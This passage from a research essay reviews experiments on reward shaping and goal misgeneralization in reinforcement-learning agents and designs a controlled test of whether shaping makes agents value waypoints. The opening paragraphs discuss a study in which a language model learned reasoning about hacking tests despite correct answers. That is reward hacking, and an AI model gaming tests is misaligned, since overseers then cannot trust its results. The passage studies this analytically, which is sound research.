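Other commenters disputed how much credit shard theory deserves. Oliver Daniels objected that work on goal misgeneralization and deceptive AI already covered policies that get high reward for the wrong reasons. Someone else replied that this case is different because thinking about hacks did not help the model produce honest answers and was learned as a reflex. A third commenter thought the result follows from how policy-gradient training works, and that the good parts of shard theory mostly explain such training to people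 in AI safety. This commenter thought the explanation still deserves credit.

A more serious objection, raised by one commenter, concerns what the experiment tested. Training on a piece of written reasoning makes the model write similar reasoning more often, but Turner's older claim was about the hidden computation that produces the output, which training need not strengthen. This objection seems right, and it agrees with Turner's own correction of his essay. The training made the model imitate whole responses, including their talk about tests. The experiment shows that correct final answers do not guarantee honest behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how a numerical reward strengthens hidden influences on decisions.

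There was also a dispute about whether the model faced a new situation. Azarbal and colleagues stress that the training and test problems came from the same source. A commenter on the post later replied that there was still a shift, because the training set left out every response with a hack and the test did not. The practical importance is limited in any case, since Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

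### From these results to shaping

The CoinRun result shows that an unchanged optimum does not guarantee unchanged values. Going right and going to the coin were both optimal in training, but the two policies behave differently when the coin moves. This doesn't show that shaping affects which policy an agent learns. None of these studies compared agents with and without potential-based shaping, and the changes they made could influence goals in ways that shaping cannot. Randomly placed coins and high-regret levels exposed the agent to situations where the two goals earned different returns. The altered prompt changed what the language model learned to write when given no instruction.

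Shaping can affect which of two tied goals an agent learns only by changing the course of learning, for example by adding noise to the updates or altering exploration. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents consistently learned the same wrong goals across several random seeds, which give each run different starting parameters and experience. If these differences rarely changed the goal, a little extra noise from shaping probably wouldn't either.

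A steady push in one direction might have more effect, and their training program would have allowed one. Shaping would not have cancelled exactly, because the program used λ = 0.95, rescaled the rewards, and had the critic share most of its layers with the policy. With a potential that rises toward the right, the lagging critic would have reinforced steps to the right before the agent first found a coin. This could hardly have made the outcome worse in the original levels, where agents learned to go right anyway. It could matter more when 2% of the coins are in random places, because the unshaped agents then mostly learn to seek the coin, and the push could replace that better goal with going right.

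## What have comparisons of shaped and unshaped agents shown, and what would a clean test need?

To find out whether shaping can replace one goal with another, researchers would need to train matched agents with and without potential-based shaping, then test them where the waypoint and the goal are in different places. Searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no such experiment, though they did not cover forums or the wider web. Many papers compare shaped and unshaped agents, but they measure how fast the agents learn and how well they score, usually on the training task.

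### Speed and score on the training task

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko took their potentials from a vision-language model, a program that accepts images and text. Given two camera images of a simulated robot arm and a short task description, the model picks the image closer to success. A second network learns from many such choices to score single images. The score, scaled between 0 and 0.9, is the potential. Since the goal reward is 1, reaching the goal still earns a positive reward when the potential drops to zero.

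They ran this method five times on each of seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave. With the sparse task reward alone, runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best behaviour, but many never reached it and scored zero. Shaping sped up learning clearly in five tasks and slightly in the other two. On the window and button tasks, every shaped run approached the optimal policy within 200,000 steps.

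The vision-language models were often wrong. Their answers were right 55% to 75% of the time in the five tasks where shaping clearly helped, but only 48% of the time for opening a drawer and 49% for opening a door. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. Errors like these did more damage when the agent received the learned score itself instead of changes in the score, interfering with learning in three of the five tasks.

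One experiment in the paper bears on learned values, although it had a different purpose. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a chosen share of the time, and trained 20 agents at each setting to open the door. When every answer was wrong, the potential was highest in the states furthest from success. Agents trained at this setting did worse than unshaped ones at first, but later did better. If the early rewards had built a strong and lasting attachment to staying away from the door, these agents should have kept failing. However, staying away from the door reduces an agent's return in this task, so training would have weakened any such attachment. It would not weaken an attachment to a waypoint on the only route to the goal in the same way.

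*Rewarding DINO* (2026) also uses a learned image score as the potential, for PPO agents on eight robot-arm tasks that the score had already been trained on. The paper says the theorem's guarantee does not apply, because the score depends on a partial view of the state. This seems too cautious, because if each simulator state produces one image, a score for the image is also a score for the state, and the shaping terms cancel as usual. A limited view can still affect learning, because a critic can't learn the shift in expected returns if its input lacks the information the potential depends on.

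*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reports a larger comparison, with 160 PPO runs and 10 runs per condition. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Their agents saw only a small area in front of them and had to cross a grid with lava or walls in the way. On the lava task, a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles sped up learning. The p-values, corrected for the number of tests, ranged from 0.007 to 0.0499, so the weakest result is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

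A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal did not detectably speed up learning, and it more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. This is likely because the straight line often crosses lava, so the potential rises as the agent approaches the edge. If so, shaping pushed the agent toward high-potential states, as it does when the critic lags. But an agent that dies in lava never reaches the goal, so training should reverse the push here too.

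### From sparse to dense rewards

Two papers on rewards that change during training also tested agents in altered surroundings. In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) drew on the observation that toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They gave some agents a sparse reward at first and added shaping later. Other agents had only the sparse reward throughout, had shaping throughout, or started with shaping and then lost it. The potential increased as the agent got closer to its goal. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this work with two mazes built in Minecraft.

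The table gives average performance from the 2025 paper. For agents that switched rewards, it shows the result for the best of three switching times, all in roughly the first third of training.

| Task | Sparse throughout | Shaped throughout | Sparse, then shaped | Shaped, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaches a point | 0.0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 0 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
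| Cross-shaped maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 57.3 |
| Cross-shaped maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The first two columns directly compare unshaped and shaped agents. Shaping made a large difference to the robot arm, which never succeeded without it, but mostly a small difference in the mazes. The spreads reported for the mazes range from 0.01 to 0.08, while the scores go up to 82, so the spreads are probably fractions and mean 1 to 8 points. Some of the differences in score are no larger than these spreads. The switched agents also have an advantage in the table, because each had three chances to do well. In a moon-landing task, the best switching time gave a score of 168.9 and another gave 63.4, with a spread of 160.6.

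Two of the tests changed the conditions after training. In one, built in the game Doom, the agent starts in the corner of a square room that contains a card and a skull, and has to walk to whichever it is told to find. Agents trained with three wall textures and were then tested with three new ones. In the other, set in the cross-shaped maze, agents trained on two of the goals and then had to reach all three. Agents that switched from sparse to shaped rewards did best in both tests.

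Both tests measured performance, but a success rate doesn't show whether an agent that fails in a room with new walls got lost or was competently heading for something else. Recording how often each agent walked to the wrong object would have helped distinguish these cases. However, the potential in these tasks rises toward the goal, so an agent that had come to value high-potential places would still behave like one that valued the goal.

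Some of the shaping in these experiments may also not be potential-based, despite its name. In the Doom task, the agent gets 5 points for coming within 100 units of the right object, in a room 700 units wide, and the description includes no deduction for moving away. In Minecraft, the agent gets 0.001 for a step closer to a nearby goal, and the reward is "withdrawn" when it moves away. This is close to a difference in potential if "withdrawn" means subtracted. The theorem also requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends at the goal, but the potential is highest there and the printed algorithm makes no exception for the end of an episode.

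The last column of the table gives some evidence about whether early shaping has lasting effects. The robot arm received shaping for its first 1,000 to 3,000 episodes out of 25,000 and then only the sparse reward. It finished with a score of zero whichever of the three times shaping stopped, so what it had learned from shaping was not enough to keep it reaching the target. This is only mild evidence against the idea that early rewards for approaching something leave a lasting attraction to it, because the arm may not have learned much by the time shaping stopped, and because a constant penalty for each step gave later training a signal that could change what the arm had learned.

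Park and colleagues attribute the better results to "wide minima". Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, moving them toward a minimum. If the minimum is wide, small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and earlier research links wide minima to better performance on new data. To measure width, they estimated how much the policy's loss could rise when the parameters moved a distance of 0.02 in the worst direction. A smaller rise means a wider minimum.

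The figures don't support the explanation well. For the moon lander, the best switched agents scored 7.46, against 8.97 for sparse and 8.71 for shaped agents, but the spreads were about 3 to 4. For the robot arm, agents that never succeeded had the lowest figure, 0.09, against 0.61 for the best agents. Park and colleagues reasonably suggest that agents without a reward signal stop changing, which makes the measure misleading for them. The papers also give this measure only for tasks without altered surroundings, so nobody can check whether the agents with wide minima were the ones that coped with new walls.

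The width of a minimum would not show what an agent seeks in any case, because the measure uses the loss on recorded training experience. A network that seeks the waypoint and one that seeks the goal can choose the same actions throughout that experience and reach equally wide minima.

### Added rewards that can change the optimum

Experiments with other kinds of dense reward can't settle the question, because the added reward may change which policy is best. An agent that seeks a waypoint might then be following the best policy for its changed reward. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, none of the 20 runs with a bonus that was not potential-based learned the task. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a badly designed reward for reaching an intermediate state keeps the agent there permanently. The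 paper also analyses checkpoints that an agent can't revisit within an episode, and rewards for reaching these checkpoints can make the task easier to solve.

An appendix to the 2024 toddler paper describes a warehouse robot that has to pick up a requested shelf, deliver it and put it back. In the largest warehouse, agents that received rewards for all three from the start failed completely. Park and colleagues got the best results from agents that had only the delivery reward for the first three million steps. A shard theorist might expect this, since picking up a shelf is only a step towards delivering it, and agents rewarded for it early could have come to value it. But these rewards are not differences in potential, and poor exploration would explain the failure equally well.

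*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses shaping for how well agents cope with change. The agents train in one simulated world, and an outer search adjusts the shaping to improve their return in copies of that world where two physical quantities have been multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 3. The search selects for high return under altered physics, not for keeping the original optimum. It could produce sturdier walking robots, but a robot that falls less often need not have a different goal.

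*Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) uses differences of a learned value as a reward and evaluates agents in unseen environments. It examines whether the value estimates remain accurate there, but the CoinRun critic showed that their accuracy is separate from what the agent pursues.

### Four groups of agents

A clean test needs a task in which waypoint-seeking and goal-seeking look the same during training. Suppose every training maze has a wall across the middle with one doorway, filled by a red tile. The doorway and the goal are in different places each time, so the agent can't succeed by always going right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The potential is 0 on the near side of the wall, 0.5 on the tile and beyond it, and 0 when the episode ends.

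Ignoring discounting, shaping then gives the agent 0.5 for stepping onto the tile, takes 0.5 away if it steps back, and reduces the reward at the goal to 0.5. Four groups of agents would train in these mazes:

- an unshaped group, which receives only the goal reward
- a shaped group with an ordinary critic
- a shaped group whose critic subtracts the potential from its output
- a group that gets a plain bonus of 0.5 the first time it reaches the tile in each episode, with no later deduction

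The researchers can use the group with the adjusted critic to check the program. Given the same random numbers, its updates should match those of the unshaped group. If they don't, something in the program has broken the cancellation. Rounding errors can grow over a long run, so the researchers should compare the early updates number by number. A few runs are enough, because the updates should be equal in every run, not just similar on average.

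The plain bonus tests whether the experiment can detect an attachment at all. Agents in this group receive the same bonus as shaped agents when they first reach the tile, but they don't lose it later. They receive it only once per episode so that they don't loop back to collect it again. If these agents show no more interest in red tiles than unshaped agents do, a negative result for shaping would mean little.

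A clean test would also need to control for colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for a yellow gem over a red line that Langosco and colleagues found, and traced it to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent happened to use to detect its target. A network might therefore prefer red for reasons unrelated to shaping. Using a different tile colour in half of each group's runs would keep this from affecting the comparison.

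### Fair comparisons during training

Shaped agents may learn faster than unshaped ones, which makes it unclear when to compare them. After the same number of steps, the shaped agents may have been close to the optimum for longer. When both groups first reach the same return, the shaped agents may have had less training. Researchers should therefore save each network at regular intervals and compare the groups both at equal numbers of steps and at equal returns on the original reward. If the groups differ only at equal numbers of steps, the difference probably comes from learning speed.

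Runs in which the agent never learns are a harder problem. In the vision-language experiments, many unshaped agents never found the goal, and in the grid-crossing experiments, some shaped agents got stuck in loops. Leaving out such runs would compare nearly all of one group with only the lucky members of the other. An easier task avoids this but shortens the period before the first success, when a lagging critic has the most effect. A reasonable compromise is a task that almost every unshaped agent learns, but only after a long search. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as having learned and report all the runs.

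The most informative setting to vary is λ, the weight on later prediction errors. Suppose an agent steps onto the tile and straight back off while its critic still outputs zero. The shaping terms add 0.5 × (1 − λ) to the estimated advantage of the first step. That is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.025 at the common setting of 0.95, and zero at λ = 1. If a lagging critic makes agents value the tile, the difference between shaped and unshaped agents should be larger at lower λ, appear early in training, and stop growing once the critic has learned the shift.

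Training only at λ = 0.95 would be a weak test because the expected effect is small. Low values of λ also change how well agents learn with or without shaping, so each shaped group needs an unshaped group with the same λ.

### What to measure

After training, the researchers would freeze the networks and place the agents in new mazes. The goal would be visible in one direction, and the red tile would be in a dead end at the same distance in the other. The basic measurement would be how often an agent goes to the tile first.

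A raw percentage of first visits to the red tile would be hard to interpret, because some agents will enter the dead end by accident and others may approach any tile. Repeating each test with a grey tile in the same place gives a baseline rate to subtract. If an agent goes to the red tile first in 30% of mazes and to the grey tile first in 12%, its score is 18 percentage points. Mazes without a tile would show whether the agent can still find the goal, which would distinguish lost ability from a changed goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also draw this distinction.

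The score should be a matter of degree because a yes-or-no label can hide partial adjustment, as an example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows. In a grid world with monsters, agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields, which stop being useful once the monsters are gone. In longer episodes, these agents then collected fewer shields and more apples than before, but did not adjust as far as agents trained on 200-step episodes.

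An agent's behavior at the tile also matters. Staying on the tile would suggest a different cause than repeatedly stepping on and off it, as with the waiting and pacing described earlier. An agent that visits the tile once and then goes to the goal may just have learned a two-part route.

Measurements inside the network can show whether the tile itself is responsible. Researchers could first train a probe, a simple classifier, to read the tile's position from the policy's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and shaping may put it there just because the policy shares layers with the critic. Researchers could then change that activity, for example by replacing it with activity from a maze where the tile is elsewhere, as in the work on the cheese-seeking network. If shaping has made the tile's position influence decisions, this replacement should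 redirect shaped agents more often than unshaped ones.

### How many runs

The unit of comparison has to be the training run, because testing one agent in many mazes doesn't show how an agent from another run would behave. Suppose researchers train five agents per group and test each in 100 mazes, and agents go to the tile about half the time. If the researchers treat the 500 trials in each group as independent, they get a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between groups. If agents from different runs differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true standard error is about 10 points.

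The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 = 35.3, or 36 runs per group. Testing each agent in only 100 mazes adds noise of up to 5 points to its score, which raises the requirement to about 40 runs. The standard deviation of 15 is an assumption, so a small pilot study should be run first to estimate it. If it were 25, each group would need about 98 runs.

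With five runs per group, as in most of the vision-language comparisons, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 27 points, and with ten runs about 19 points. Both figures are too low for such small samples, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Testing the ordinary shaped, unshaped and plain-bonus groups across three values of λ would take 324 runs, about twice as many as in the grid-crossing study, which is feasible for small mazes. Showing that the effect of shaping changes with λ would take more runs, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting a 10-point change between two values of λ would take about 71 runs in each of the four groups involved.

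Even so, the test would measure shifts in the average and miss rare outcomes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that about 1 in 500 agents had learned to solve the task in an unusual way. A group of 36 runs has only a 7% chance of including at least one agent that rare.

### Reading the results

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The adjusted-critic group differs from the unshaped group from the first updates | The program breaks the cancellation, and the other comparisons are unreliable until someone fixes it |
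| The plain-bonus group seeks tiles no more than the unshaped group | The test is too insensitive, or raw rewards at waypoints don't build attachments in this task |
| Shaped agents seek tiles more, and the gap widens as λ falls | The push from a lagging critic has left a lasting preference |
| Shaped agents seek tiles more, by a similar amount even at λ = 1 | Shared network layers, noise or changed exploration are responsible |
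| Shaped agents have the same average score but vary more | Shaping adds noise that affects individual runs without favouring the waypoint |
| Shaped and unshaped agents seek tiles equally often | Agents may come to value a necessary waypoint, but shaping does not detectably add to this |

The third result would be the best evidence for a shard-style account, since it would confirm both the predicted direction of the effect and the conditions predicted to strengthen it. It would not support the claim that raw rewards build attachments by themselves, because the adjusted-critic agents receive the same raw rewards. If the fourth result appeared, training the critic and the policy as separate networks would show whether shared layers caused it.

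If the shaped and unshaped groups had equal average scores, 36 runs in each would give a 95% interval for the difference of about 7 points either side of zero. That would rule out a large shift toward the waypoint in this maze, at this λ and with this potential. A task with a larger potential or a much longer search for the first reward could still produce one.
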